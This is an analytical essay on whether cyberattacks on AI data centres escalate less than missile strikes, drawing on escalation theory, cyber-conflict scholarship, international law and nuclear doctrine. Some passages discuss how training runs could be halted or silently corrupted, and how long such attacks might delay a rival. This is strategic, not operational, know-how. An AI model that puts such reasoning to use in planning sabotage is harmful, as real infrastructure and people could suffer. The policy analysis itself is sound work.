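# Do non-lethal cyberattacks on AI infrastructure escalate less than physical strikes?

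## What is being compared when a cyberattack is called less escalatory than a strike?

States that fear a rival's AI project have two broad ways to stop it by force. A kinetic strike uses missiles, drones or bombs against the data centres where the rival trains its models. A cyber operation uses computer networks to spy on, disrupt, corrupt or damage the same machines, and is called a cyberattack when it goes beyond spying. Strategists often assume that cyber operations carry less risk of war, largely because they can be non-lethal, meaning that they cause no deaths directly. Governments weighing a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from gaining a future capability, would rely heavily on that assumption.

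The question became practical in 2025 and 2026. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), by an AI safety researcher and two technology executives, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which any state racing for AI dominance expects rivals to sabotage its project. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Iran attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged another in Bahrain.

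### Escalation, thresholds and firebreaks

Escalation is a response that raises a conflict's intensity or widens its scope, as judged by the parties to it. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study for the US Air Force, argues that extra violence counts as escalation only when at least one party believes the conflict has changed in kind. Its example is the American war on Japan. The submarine campaign against Japanese shipping grew from near insignificance until it had destroyed the country's economy, but no single sinking changed the terms of the war. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 did change them, and so did the atomic bombing of Hiroshima that August. The Tokyo raid had caused more death and damage, but leaders on both sides saw the use of a new weapon at Hiroshima as the start of a new phase.

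A threshold is a line that parties see themselves or their enemies as crossing. The important one for a would-be saboteur is the escalation threshold, the point beyond which a state answers an act with armed force rather than lesser measures. A firebreak is a widely recognised line between kinds of weapon that makes leaders reluctant to cross from one to the next. The standard example is the line between conventional and nuclear arms. Thresholds exist in people's minds, so they are hard for outsiders to locate, and sometimes hard even for the people who hold them. RAND doubts that American leaders could know how they would answer the deliberate destruction of US satellites until it happened. Leaders would probably not know in advance how they would answer a foreign attack on their country's leading AI project either.

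Analysts disagree about whether escalation thresholds depend on an attack's effects, meaning how much harm it does, or on its means, meaning the kind of weapon used. Schneider (2020), in *Thresholds in Cyberspace*, finds both sorts of threshold in world politics. Nuclear use and the taboo on chemical and biological weapons depend on means, while invasion and attacks on civilians depend on effects. Two minor episodes in NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia show that means can matter by themselves. Alliance planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one target for purely operational reasons, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the choice as a major escalation. Italy also refused to host F-117 stealth aircraft, which dismayed American officers who saw little political difference between a 2,000-pound bomb dropped from an F-117 and the same bomb dropped from an F-16.

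If a firebreak also separates cyberattacks from physical strikes, a state that loses a power station to malware will respond more mildly than one that loses it to a missile. Schneider herself ranks cyber operations with purely virtual effects low, alongside sanctions and intelligence work, but marks the position of violent, strategic or overt ones as uncertain.

"Low down" refers to the escalation ladder, an image that the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn introduced in 1965. His ladder had 44 rungs, more than half of them involving some use of nuclear weapons. *Reconstructing the Ladder*, a student prize essay by Lo, Ng and Lo, explains that the image is better than a choice between peace and war, or a dial that a government can set wherever it likes, because states move in steps and have to choose which step. But the image misleads in ways that matter for cyberattacks. Dissimilar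 acts have no agreed order. RAND, for example, asks whether the first conventional bombing of a city would look more or less extreme than the first gas attack on a military target. The ladder also obscures the fact that governments quite often escalate by accident, since nobody climbs a ladder by accident. RAND prefers the image of crossing a treacherous mountainside with the worst outcome at the bottom.

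Hendrycks and colleagues sketch an escalation ladder for attacks on AI projects. It starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and kinetic strikes on the same targets to wider hostilities. They place every cyber rung below every kinetic one. That ordering may be right, but it needs evidence.

Retaliation need not be escalation. After Germany introduced poison gas in the First World War, the Allies used it too, and neither side regarded the Allied reply as a significant further step. Valeriano (2020), in *Managing Escalation Under Layered Cyber Deterrence*, distinguishes two ways a victim can escalate after a cyberattack. A victim that answers with costlier cyber means has escalated within the cyber domain, while one that answers with force has breached what he calls the "cyber-kinetic threshold". A victim can also reply in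 kind and at the same level, so "the attack provoked retaliation" can describe at least three outcomes, and people who worry about starting a war have only the armed response in mind.

### What there is to disrupt at a training facility

A training run, the computation that produces an AI model, lasts weeks or months and typically uses tens of thousands of chips called graphics processing units (GPUs) at once. The research group Epoch AI divides the facility's hardware into servers, which contain the GPUs, ordinary processors and storage; switches, which join the servers into a single network; and cooling, lighting and power equipment. The software consists of the training program, the data and the model's weights, which are the numbers the run produces.

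Cooling and power supply dominate the design of an AI data centre. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard Nvidia rack of 72 GPUs, a little over two metres tall, whose processors draw more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times the usual load of a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot carry away that much heat efficiently, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which flows to chillers or cooling towers outdoors. Electricity comes from the public grid, an on-site power plant, or both, with diesel generators as backup. Much of this equipment is in plain view, and Epoch AI's staff identify sites in satellite images by their cooling units, rows of generators and substations, as described in the *Methodology* for its data-centre database.

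Most of the cost of an AI data center is the equipment inside it. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of computing power costs about $38 billion, with $26 billion going to servers and networking and $12 billion to land, buildings and utilities. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, will take about two years to build, though the AI company xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days.

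Cyber operations against such a place fall into four classes by effect. The mildest is spying, which copies information without disrupting the run. Spying is not in principle an attack, but a victim that finds an intruder in its systems has to guess the intruder's purpose. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, warns in the nuclear setting that a state could mistake cyber espionage for a cyberattack, and a contributor to an Atlantic Council discussion observed that reconnaissance and offensive operations often differ only in the operator's intent. A government under attack will therefore find it harder to classify an operation by effect than a historian would afterward.

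A cyberattack may also interrupt a training run that later resumes. An attack that does only this adds to interruptions that operators already know how to handle. A single GPU failure can halt an entire job, according to *MoFa* (2025), a paper on modelling the performance of training systems, so developers save the state of the model at intervals and restart from the last saved copy. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), by Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta and elsewhere, reports a failure about every 18 minutes at that scale from ordinary causes. A conventional restart took up to ten minutes, which left only 44 per cent of the time for useful work. Restarting just the affected group of machines while the others carried on cut the stall to three minutes and raised useful time to 80 per cent.

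With silent corruption, by contrast, the run continues and nothing raises an alarm, but the results are wrong. This also happens by accident. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of faulty GPUs, cites Meta's count of six unplanned interruptions from silent data corruption in 54 days of training, and Google's estimate of one such event every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. In a run on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues attributed 37 interruptions to numerical errors or silent corruption. Finding the seven machines responsible took between several hours and several days. The delay that deliberate corruption would cause depends on how long it goes unnoticed. The risk of escalation does too, because a government that blames a faulty chip has nobody to retaliate against.

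The most serious class of cyberattack physically damages power or cooling equipment, and perhaps the chips that depend on it. These attacks begin to resemble missile strikes because the owner has to replace broken machinery, the outage is hard to hide, and the harm extends beyond the site if the equipment also serves a town.

### Why "cyber" and "non-lethal" are separate properties

That last possibility shows why a cyberattack is not inherently harmless. "Cyber" describes the means of an attack and "non-lethal" describes one of its effects, so an attack can be one without being the other.

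| | Causes no deaths directly | Causes deaths |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyber** | Stuxnet, the malware that attacked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant | Malware shuts down a power plant that also supplies a hospital, and patients die (hypothetical) |
| **Kinetic** | A missile destroys an uncrewed satellite (hypothetical) | The firebombing of Tokyo, March 1945 |

Loose versions of the claim compare the top left cell, a non-lethal cyberattack, with the bottom right one, a lethal strike. Those cells differ in both weapon and death toll, so either could explain a milder response to the cyberattack. Testing whether the weapon matters requires a comparison within a column, where the death toll is similar. Comparing within a row shows whether deaths matter. If they matter much more than the weapon does, a night-time strike on an unstaffed substation might escalate less than a cyberattack that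 causes deaths by blacking out a city.

A non-lethal attack can still do great damage. The World (2022) reported an experiment by Leal and Musgrave in which members of the public favoured the same level of retaliation for a cyberattack that caused billions of dollars of economic damage as they did for several deaths. A gigawatt training site holds about $26 billion of computing equipment, so an attack that ruined a large part of it would cause damage on that scale even if no one was hurt.

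### Three comparisons

Evidence on whether cyberattacks escalate less comes from surveys, wargames and history, and much of the disagreement arises because these sources compare different things.

One comparison holds the damage fixed and varies only the means. For example, either malware or a drone burns out the same data centre's transformers. This isolates the effect of the weapon, so it is the proper test for a firebreak between cyber and physical attacks. Such matched pairs almost never occur in history, but researchers can present hypothetical ones in a survey. Kreps and Schneider did so in 2019 and found the public less willing to support retaliation against the cyber version, according to *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study of covert attacks and public opinion.

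Another comparison sets the typical cyberattack against the typical strike, as states actually carry them out. The historical record is well suited to this comparison, and on its face it suggests that cyberattacks escalate less. Valeriano notes that most cyber operations have drawn no response. But most have also done little damage, and states may use cyber tools mainly in disputes they already want to keep quiet. Cyberattacks could therefore look less escalatory in the record even if governments responded only to the harm done, whatever the means.

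A government planning a preventive attack wants to delay the rival's programme by some length of time, so it needs to compare how likely each method of causing that delay is to bring a military reply. The answer depends on how much harm each method must do to cause the delay. Suppose the aim is a delay of 122 days, the time xAI reportedly took to build Colossus. An attacker who could only force ten-minute restarts would need over 17,000 of them, not counting any work lost since the last saved copy. That would not be a typical cyber operation. The realistic alternatives are physical damage, corruption that stays hidden for months, or a long campaign of repeated attacks. Valeriano thinks repeated attacks on the same state are likely to provoke dramatic escalation after a certain point.

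So a result for attacks that do equal damage does not carry over to attacks that cause equal delay. People might forgive a given amount of damage more readily when code causes it, but cyber sabotage could still be the more dangerous way to delay an AI project by a year if it had to damage a dozen sites to match one well-aimed strike. Or states might respond to equal damage in the same way whatever the weapon, and a cyberattack could still be the safer way to cause that delay because it corrupted a model without breaking anything the victim could see.

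Valeriano calls Stuxnet escalatory compared with an earlier, probing version of the malware, but de-escalatory compared with the conventional air strike on Natanz that Israel was demanding at the time. Calling it de-escalatory makes sense only if that strike was a real option and the malware delayed Iran enough to substitute for it.

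## Why might cyberattacks escalate less, and when might they escalate more?

In January 2017, American intelligence and military leaders warned Congress that states with offensive cyber tools might escalate quickly in a future crisis, because each side would have an incentive to strike first. Two years later, no exchange of cyberattacks between states had escalated that way. In *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, Borghard and Lonergan (2019) argue that this is because cyber operations are poorly suited to escalation.

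### Why a victim might hold back

A state that has just suffered a cyberattack may be unable to answer with a worse one, because it may not have access to an important target at that moment. The control systems of power stations and weapons often run on networks with no internet connection, so an attacker needs an agent on site or tampered equipment in the supply chain. Malware also has to fit its target, whereas one type of bomb will destroy a hangar or a factory. Stuxnet reached computers around the world but did its damage only at Natanz, because its makers had written it for the particular Siemens controllers there. Access also doesn't last. General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said in 2019 that its tools rarely lasted six months, whereas a guided bomb stays usable for five to fifteen years. Borghard and Lonergan infer that cyber exchanges will come in bursts, with gaps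 while each side rebuilds its access, and that these gaps give both sides time to calm down.

A state could avoid the wait by planting malware in a rival's systems beforehand, and 2018 reports of Russian code in American infrastructure suggest that some states do. Borghard and Lonergan accept this, but doubt that the access would last long once both sides started hunting for intruders.

Even a cyberattack that is ready to use may do too little harm to count as escalation. Most cyberattacks disrupt data, which the victim can often restore. Borghard and Lonergan use Hurricane Sandy to illustrate the worst case. The storm cut power to more than 8.5 million people in the United States in 2012, some of them for months, and about 50 of the 159 deaths there came from the outages. Borghard and Lonergan call that toll minor compared with what even limited military force can do, but it is large by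 political standards. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, recall that President Trump came close to bombing Iran in June 2019 after attacks on oil tankers and the loss of one uncrewed drone.

A state may also lose a valuable source of intelligence by retaliating with a single cyberattack. The access needed to damage a network usually lets the attacker read what is on it too, and an attack helps the defender find that access. The retaliating state must establish who attacked it, then decide how much secret evidence to show allies and voters to justify a harsh response.

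These points explain why a victim might not retaliate with a cyberattack, but not why it would refrain from bombing. A furious government with no good cyber option might even use missiles sooner. Borghard and Lonergan name this as the leading danger when the stakes are high and one side wants to escalate. They expect it to be rare, because a single cyber incident seldom does enough damage to justify force and because cyberattacks have not caused the kind of bloodshed that leads the public to demand it. So the restraint that matters most to a saboteur, restraint from armed force, depends mainly on the attack doing little harm. That is a fair assumption about a typical cyberattack, but a much weaker one about an attack meant to set back a rival's most valued project by a year.

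Borghard, who now publishes as Erica Lonergan, and Shawn Lonergan later argued in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023) that cyber operations can help calm a crisis. They reason that because an attack's effects fade and its sponsor stays in some doubt, a leader can act without making a public commitment and the rival keeps room to back down. They also warn that this ambiguity may mean the two sides never agree on what an operation meant.

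### Secrets that both sides keep

The political scientist Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that rival governments often limit escalation by colluding, without any formal agreement, to keep each other's covert actions out of public view. This reason for restraint does not depend on the damage being small. In the early 1950s, for instance, Soviet pilots secretly fought American airmen over Korea. The US government knew but said nothing, because the news would have brought demands at home for a wider war. Soviet leaders' efforts to hide the pilots' role still showed that they wanted to keep the fighting limited.

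A government that detects sabotage and identifies the attacker may take the attacker's silence as a sign that it wants to avoid war. If the government wants the same, it can call the damage an accident or say nothing, and respond quietly or not at all. This works only while outsiders don't know about the attack. Healey and Jervis think that leaders may have no choice but to respond forcefully once a strategic cyberattack becomes public. The government may not be able to keep the attack secret, because private companies own much of the infrastructure where someone might find the evidence. Silent corruption of a training run would leave the government the option of a quiet response, but a substation fire would not, whether malware or a drone started it. Secrecy is also not unique to cyber operations, since sabotage by a bribed technician can be just as deniable.

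Secrecy can also make escalation more likely. About 1.2 million people in the US government hold top-secret clearances, but Healey and Jervis guess that only a few dozen of them know both what the US is doing to a given rival and what that rival is doing back, so a rival's reprisal looks like an unprovoked attack to everyone else.

### The damage or the weapon

American policy has tended to assume the effects-based view, which holds that only the harm from an attack matters. Farrell and Glaser (2017) argue in *The Role of Effects, Saliencies and Norms in U.S. Cyberwar Doctrine* that, on this view, a victim should choose whichever reply works best, which will often be a physical strike. They allow one exception, a cyberattack that "leaves something to chance". Such an attack may deter because neither side can fully control its consequences.

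Cyberattacks may also escalate less because of focal points, an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people who lose each other in a strange city may both go to the main railway station because each expects the other to think of it. Rivals could similarly come to treat the line between cyberattacks and physical strikes as the obvious place to stop, even without an agreement. A missile strike in response to malware would then look like an escalation even if it did no more damage than the malware.

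On this version of the means-based view, restraint lasts only while each side believes that the other recognises the same line. The line also favours whoever attacks first using code, because the victim must then choose whether to cross it. But the line need not fall between code and explosives. Farrell and Glaser suggest that the United States might promote a norm against large-scale attacks on civilian infrastructure. Under that norm, a cyberattack that blacked out a city would cross the line.

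### How a crisis could reverse the effect

Healey and Jervis believe that optimists and pessimists are each partly right. They think the same kind of operation can calm or inflame a dispute, depending on the political situation, and they name four mechanisms.

In quiet times, or when both sides strongly want to limit a dispute, cyber operations work as a pressure release by giving states a less violent way to respond. In June 2019, Trump called off air strikes on Iran at the last minute, worried by an estimate of 150 casualties, and instead approved a disruptive attack on Iranian computer systems. Iran did not respond with violence.

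In the "Spark" scenario, a war starts in cyberspace. States compete over the same networks, each intrusion seems to justify the next, and eventually one goes too far. According to American intelligence, President Putin interfered in the 2016 American election partly because he believed the United States was behind the Panama Papers, a leak of embarrassing financial records. American operators later disrupted the main Russian troll farm. This exchange illustrates the build-up, but it stayed well short of armed conflict.

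Healey and Jervis think the build-up is general. The US military's central cyber force had about 25 people in 1998, more than 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018. That growth could reflect the growth of computing in those years. Their better evidence is that behaviour changed even where the technology did not. Chinese hackers broke into both American presidential campaigns in 2008 and only collected information, whereas in 2016 the Russians published what they stole.

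In Pull Out the Big Guns, a crisis that may have nothing to do with computers leads a state to launch cyberattacks it would once have held back. A state facing war over territory worries less about revealing a tool or losing a source of intelligence, and its rival is less willing to tolerate the attacks. Healey and Singh (2025), in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, cite Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine as proof that states do not always want to keep cyber operations below the level of armed conflict. Russia had already chosen war, however, so the case shows an attacker dropping its restraint but is little evidence of how a victim still at peace would react.

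In the last mechanism, Escalation Inversion, a government that thinks war is likely may use its cyber weapons before its rival fixes the vulnerabilities they depend on. There is no clear cyber precedent for this, but Healey and Jervis compare it with Japan's position in 1941, when Japan had secret torpedoes that worked in shallow harbours and good reason to use them before the Americans could adapt. James Miller, formerly the third-ranking official at the Pentagon, considers the incentives to open a war with a major attack in cyberspace and outer space "enormous".

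Which mechanism applies depends on how close war seems, how much is at stake and whether both sides still want limits. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* describes a militarised crisis as a situation in which a strategically important national interest is at stake, war has become more likely and time seems short. These three criteria are a workable test for identifying the more dangerous situations.

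Researchers cite perishable access as a reason for both restraint and escalation. Borghard and Lonergan expect a state to save a tool because using it destroys it, while Healey and Jervis expect the state to use it because waiting may destroy it too. Both describe the tool correctly, and which prediction holds depends on when the state expects to need it. A government that expects to spy for years will save its access, but it has little reason to if it expects war next week.

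The British strategist Lawrence Freedman doubts that a surprise cyberattack would gain much, since the victim would still be expected to respond, perhaps with conventional forces, while it restored power. That should deter a sensible attacker. Healey and Jervis answer that it hardly matters whether such attacks work, because policymakers behave as though they do. They are also alarmed by survey evidence that the public favors restraint after cyberattacks. Rivals who know that a victim will do little in response have more reason to attack. If states generally believe that cyber sabotage is safe, they could use it more often and so make it more dangerous.

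### Why past calm proves little

Cyber conflict developed after the Cold War, when the major powers avoided fighting each other. States may have held back in cyberspace only because they were holding back everywhere. Healey and Jervis argue that, if so, the record of restraint reflects the balance of power in those years more than any property of cyber weapons, and is a poor guide to a period with more frequent and more serious crises.

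Healey and Singh describe escalation using control theory, the engineering of systems that respond to their own outputs. Gain is the ratio of feedback to stimulus, which here means how severe a reply is relative to the attack it answers. If every reply were 1.2 times as severe as the attack before it, severity would grow about sixfold in ten rounds, while at 0.8 times it would shrink to about a tenth. Healey and Singh read the historical record as showing high gain inside cyberspace, where attacks have become steadily more intense, and low gain between cyberspace and physical war. Nobody has measured either gain, so the theory mainly clarifies what researchers would need to find out.

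Healey and Singh also consider lag, the time between a signal and a visible response. Lags are long in cyber conflict because detecting an attack, attributing it and deciding how to respond all take time. A government can suffer a reprisal for something it did long before and never regarded as a provocation.

### Telling spying from attack

A victim has to guess what an intruder is after because spying and sabotage share most of their steps. In either case, an operator finds a weakness, gets in, gains wider privileges, maps the network and tries to stay hidden before copying files or damaging something. According to Borghard and Lonergan, planners at US Cyber Command estimated in 2009 and 2010 that the first 90 per cent of the work was the same for reconnaissance, defence and attack. Some tools also do both, collecting information about the network they may later disrupt.

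A defender who finds an intruder at that stage will interpret the intrusion according to what it already believes. In ordinary times it can reasonably assume the intruder is spying, because the overwhelming majority of state cyber operations are espionage. In a crisis, the same code in the same power station looks like preparation to shut it down. The defender may then break into the suspected attacker's networks to learn more, and the other side has to interpret that intrusion too. The scholar Ben Buchanan called this the cybersecurity dilemma. Jervis had described the general problem in 1978, when he wrote that rivals can spiral into a war neither wants. He called the risk "doubly dangerous" when offence looks like defence and the attacker has the advantage. Jervis and Healey think states see both conditions in cyberspace.

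A government worried about a rival's AI project would want to spy on it long before deciding whether to sabotage it, and the rival could easily mistake the spying for sabotage.

### From a cyber operation to nuclear use

The mistake would matter most in the networks that carry nuclear warnings and orders. Lindsay (2019) points out in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that states have reason to penetrate these networks, both to gather intelligence in peacetime and to disable the other side's forces in war.

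*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) describes three routes from a cyber operation to nuclear use. In deliberate escalation, a leader chooses to use nuclear weapons as a strategy, perhaps fearing that a cyberattack will soon make it impossible to launch them. In inadvertent escalation, neither side planned to use nuclear weapons, but an attack made for conventional purposes damages something the victim needs for its nuclear forces, and the victim feels forced to use them. Accidental use results from a technical fault or a misunderstood order, without any decision to use nuclear weapons.

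Schneider argues the most likely route to escalation depends on how the attacked network is structured. A network with a few large hubs fails quickly when one of them goes down, so an attacker can be fairly sure of the result. If the hubs serve only nuclear forces, the main danger is deliberate escalation. If they also serve conventional forces, which specialists call entanglement, the main danger is inadvertent escalation. A network of many small entangled nodes is harder to disable but complicated enough to cause accidents. The safest design, with many small nodes that serve only nuclear forces, is also the least efficient and most expensive.

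The American early-warning system shows why design matters. It once relied on a few satellites whose nuclear purpose everyone understood. It now uses many sensors, often shared with conventional missions, and combines their output in centralised data centres. Losing any one sensor matters less than it used to, but the data centres have become more tempting targets.

Schneider said in the Texas National Security Review's podcast *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026) that this kind of concentration can give an attacker the confidence to strike first. In her wargames, uncertainty about cyber effects tended to slow players down, whereas international relations theorists usually worry that uncertainty causes wars. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) also stresses the role of confidence, including misplaced confidence.

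Schneider most fears operations that corrupt the data people rely on to make decisions. As a young officer watching for a North Korean attack, she learned which sensors tended to malfunction at certain times of day, so she could discount those and trust the rest. An officer who sees the merged output of far more sensors cannot do that, and may end up trusting all of the data or none of it.

No cyber operation has led to nuclear use, so these routes to it remain hypothetical. They apply to an AI facility only if it also handles military data or shares networks with systems that do, but an attacker might not know whether either is true.

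### What would prove these theories wrong

The theories overlap, but each of them rules something out.

| Theory | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Effects-based view | Equal damage brings an equal response, whatever the weapon | Milder responses to code than to explosives after the same damage |
| Firebreak, or Farrell and Glaser's focal point | Equal damage brings a milder response when code causes it | Equal responses to both, or a willingness to answer code with force |
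| Borghard and Lonergan on imperfect tools | Cyber replies come slowly and do limited harm, and armed replies are rare | Fast, mounting cyber exchanges, or armed force in answer to a single low-cost attack |
| Carson on collusion | Governments keep quiet about covert attacks that they detect, and exposure makes a harsh reply likelier | Victims that routinely publicise such attacks, or exposure that makes no difference |
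| Healey and Jervis on situations | The same operation brings a harsher response in an acute crisis than in quiet times | Mild responses that persist through several acute crises |
| Schneider on confidence | Attackers who are sure of the effect strike first more often than those in doubt | Wargames or crises in which doubt leads to early strikes |

Healey and Jervis's theory is the hardest to refute, because almost any outcome fits one of their four mechanisms if the analyst picks the mechanism afterwards. A fair test has to classify the situation before looking at the response. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, identify the best test case: a crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan, North Korea or disputed waters. If cyber tools give states any new incentive to use force, it should appear in such a crisis, and pessimists would find its absence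 hard to explain.

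## Where do states say the threshold for an armed response lies?

Most governments that have published a position take the effects-based view that a cyberattack can justify armed force if it does as much harm as a conventional attack. They disagree about how much harm is enough and whether it has to be physical, and a cyberattack on an AI data centre could raise both questions.

### Force and armed attack

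*Necessity and Proportionality in the Cyber Context* (O'Meara, 2025) explains that two articles of the UN Charter supply the framework. Article 2(4) forbids states from threatening or using force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has acted.

In its 1986 ruling on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, and that "scale and effects" distinguish them from lesser ones. A state can therefore suffer illegal force without gaining a right to use force in return. It can still complain to the Security Council, impose sanctions or take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts permitted to make the other side stop. The United States rejects this distinction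 between uses of force and armed attacks. Its officials have consistently argued that any illegal use of force triggers the right of self-defence, according to *Self-defence*, an entry in the Cyber Law Toolkit, an online legal reference hosted by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia.

The same centre convened the international experts who wrote the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 restatement of how existing law applies to cyber operations. The manual is not legally binding, but governments cite it. Under its rule 69, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. Rule 71 applies the same reasoning to armed attacks. In 2012, Harold Koh, then the US State Department's legal adviser, gave examples of cyber operations that would count as a use of force: triggering a nuclear meltdown, opening a dam above a populated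 area, and crashing aircraft by interfering with air traffic control. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2023) also lists these examples.

Those examples would probably kill people, but the test does not require deaths. On the Toolkit's reading, significant property damage is enough, so a non-lethal cyberattack can still be an armed attack.

A state hit by a cyberattack that meets this test may respond with missiles. Germany, Estonia, Finland and France say the response need not use the same means as the attack. It must be necessary and proportionate, and Germany says its purpose is to end the attack. If malware does all its damage in one burst, a government that bombs the attacker afterwards has to argue that more attacks are coming, because the law does not allow force simply as punishment.

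### When nothing breaks

The hardest legal case is an attack that wipes data, stops a service or costs billions without injuring anyone or breaking any equipment. Under the traditional view, such an attack is not a use of force. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 17*, the UN Charter's drafters rejected a proposal to extend the ban beyond armed force. *Elements of Use of Force*, a legal study from Cambridge University Press, concludes that an act which damages something other than a person or an object probably falls outside the prohibition.

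France has moved furthest from that answer. In a 2019 statement, reproduced in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *National position of France (2019)*, its defence ministry said that an operation with no physical effects might be a use of force, depending on factors such as who launched it, how deep the intrusion went and what it targeted. One example is penetrating military systems to weaken French defences. The ministry also said that a cyberattack could qualify as an armed attack if it killed many people or did "considerable physical or economic damage". On that wording, economic damage alone could be enough, but the ministry illustrates it with a more severe case, a failure of critical infrastructure that could paralyse large parts of the country, set off disasters and claim many victims.

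Other governments are more cautious. Italy has not ruled out treating the interruption of essential services as a use of force, according to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Use of force*. Finland requires death, injury or substantial material damage for an armed attack, and says that whether the collapse of a financial system could qualify "merits further consideration". It adds that any interpretation should respect the Charter's purpose of preventing escalation, which is a reason not to broaden the definition of an armed attack. Germany lists physical destruction, injury, death and serious territorial incursions as relevant factors, but not economic loss. Denmark refers to serious injury, death or significant physical damage.

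The British position is close to the Danish one. Jeremy Wright, then attorney general, said in 2018 that the right of self-defence covers cyber operations that cause, or imminently threaten, death and destruction on the scale of an armed attack. American officials have also focused on physical consequences, comparing them with the damage a bomb or missile would do. The American threshold is therefore low in the amount of damage it requires but fairly conventional in its focus on physical damage. A small amount of physical damage might meet the American threshold but not the French one. American lawyers might disagree about whether a purely economic catastrophe qualifies, though it might be enough for France.

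China and Russia have said less about their thresholds, and China has not published one for armed self-defence against a cyberattack. In UN negotiations, both governments have resisted writing self-defence into the rules for cyberspace, arguing that this would help to militarise cyberspace. A round of expert talks broke down in 2017 partly over this issue. Either government could still invoke Article 51 after a serious attack, and foreign governments would have little basis for predicting when.

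State practice has not settled the question either. France observed in 2019 that no state had categorised a cyberattack against itself as an armed attack. In 2022, Albania blamed Iran for cyberattacks on its government systems and broke off diplomatic relations in response.

### Three attacks on a training site

If a foreign state halted a training run and the developer restarted it from a saved copy a day later, the halt would fall short of an armed attack under almost every published national position. France says that force with limited or reversible effects may not qualify as one. If the run were on French territory, France would still call the halt a breach of sovereignty, as it does any effect that a foreign state produces there by digital means, and could take countermeasures.

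Whether a longer stoppage would reach the threshold is less clear. Assuming the $26 billion of computing equipment at a gigawatt site stays useful for five years, each idle day wastes about $14 million, and a 122-day stoppage wastes about $1.7 billion. That could be "considerable" economic damage, although it would not paralyse a country. An attacker could not escape this risk by splitting the campaign into small interruptions, because France reserves the right to treat individually minor attacks as one armed attack if their combined effect is grave enough.

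A corrupted model is harder to classify because every machine still works, and on the traditional view the attacker has damaged only data. The harm may come months later, when someone relies on the model. If it then gave bad instructions to a power grid and people died, Germany would count those deaths, because its position includes indirect ones. But under the Tallinn Manual's commentary, it also matters how directly the harm follows from the act, and here a developer's testing, a customer's purchase and an operator's decision all come in between. The model's purpose matters too, since corrupting a system built for the armed forces, unlike corrupting a commercial chatbot, resembles France's example of compromising French defences. Even so, France gives that as an example of a use of force, which does not automatically permit an armed reply.

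If an attack burns out power equipment, it makes little legal difference whether it used code or explosives. Denmark's examples of a possible armed attack include interference with a power station's operating system that causes serious physical damage. Whether such damage amounts to an armed attack depends on its scale. Losing one transformer might be too little for most governments, though perhaps not for the United States, while losing a whole site's power and cooling could be enough even if nobody was hurt. The Tallinn experts regarded Stuxnet as a use of force, but only some of them thought it reached the level of an armed attack.

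The saboteur would struggle to claim self-defence. Brazil and France reject preventive self-defence, and Germany says that striking a prospective attacker who has not begun an attack is unlawful. Australia accepts action at the last opportunity to prevent an attack, but only against an enemy "clearly committed" to launching one. Training a powerful model does not show that commitment, so by these standards an attack on the project that amounted to force would be illegal, even if the attacker avoided deaths.

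### What alliances and nuclear powers threaten

Declared policy indicates when a state might want to use force, as distinct from when the law allows it. NATO leaders agreed in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which treats an armed attack on one ally as an attack on all. In 2021 they added that a series of malicious cyber operations might together amount to an armed attack. They decide case by case whether to invoke Article 5, and each ally chooses its own contribution, which need not be military. A European Leadership Network commentary from around 2018 criticized the alliance for apparently having held no serious discussion of where the threshold lay.

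Nuclear doctrines deal with far more extreme cases, but some cover attacks on infrastructure without specifying the weapon used. The first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said that the "extreme circumstances" in which the United States might use nuclear weapons could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks. According to the arms-control group NTI, these included "attacks on the U.S., allied, or partner civilian population or infrastructure", and the review did not mention a minimum number of deaths. The 2010 review had no such language. A U.S. Department of Defense official described the addition as a clarification of long-standing policy, but it named civilian infrastructure as something that nuclear weapons might protect.

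The Biden administration kept the idea in its 2022 review but limited it to a "narrow range" of high-consequence, strategic-level attacks. The second Trump administration has not written a full replacement. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that the declaratory policy of Trump's first term was "very good" (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*). In August, Colby and the head of US Strategic Command confirmed that the policy would not change (Liang, 2026, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*). In a statement reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), the Pentagon likewise calls for an arsenal that can deter "nuclear and non-nuclear strategic attacks on the American homeland".

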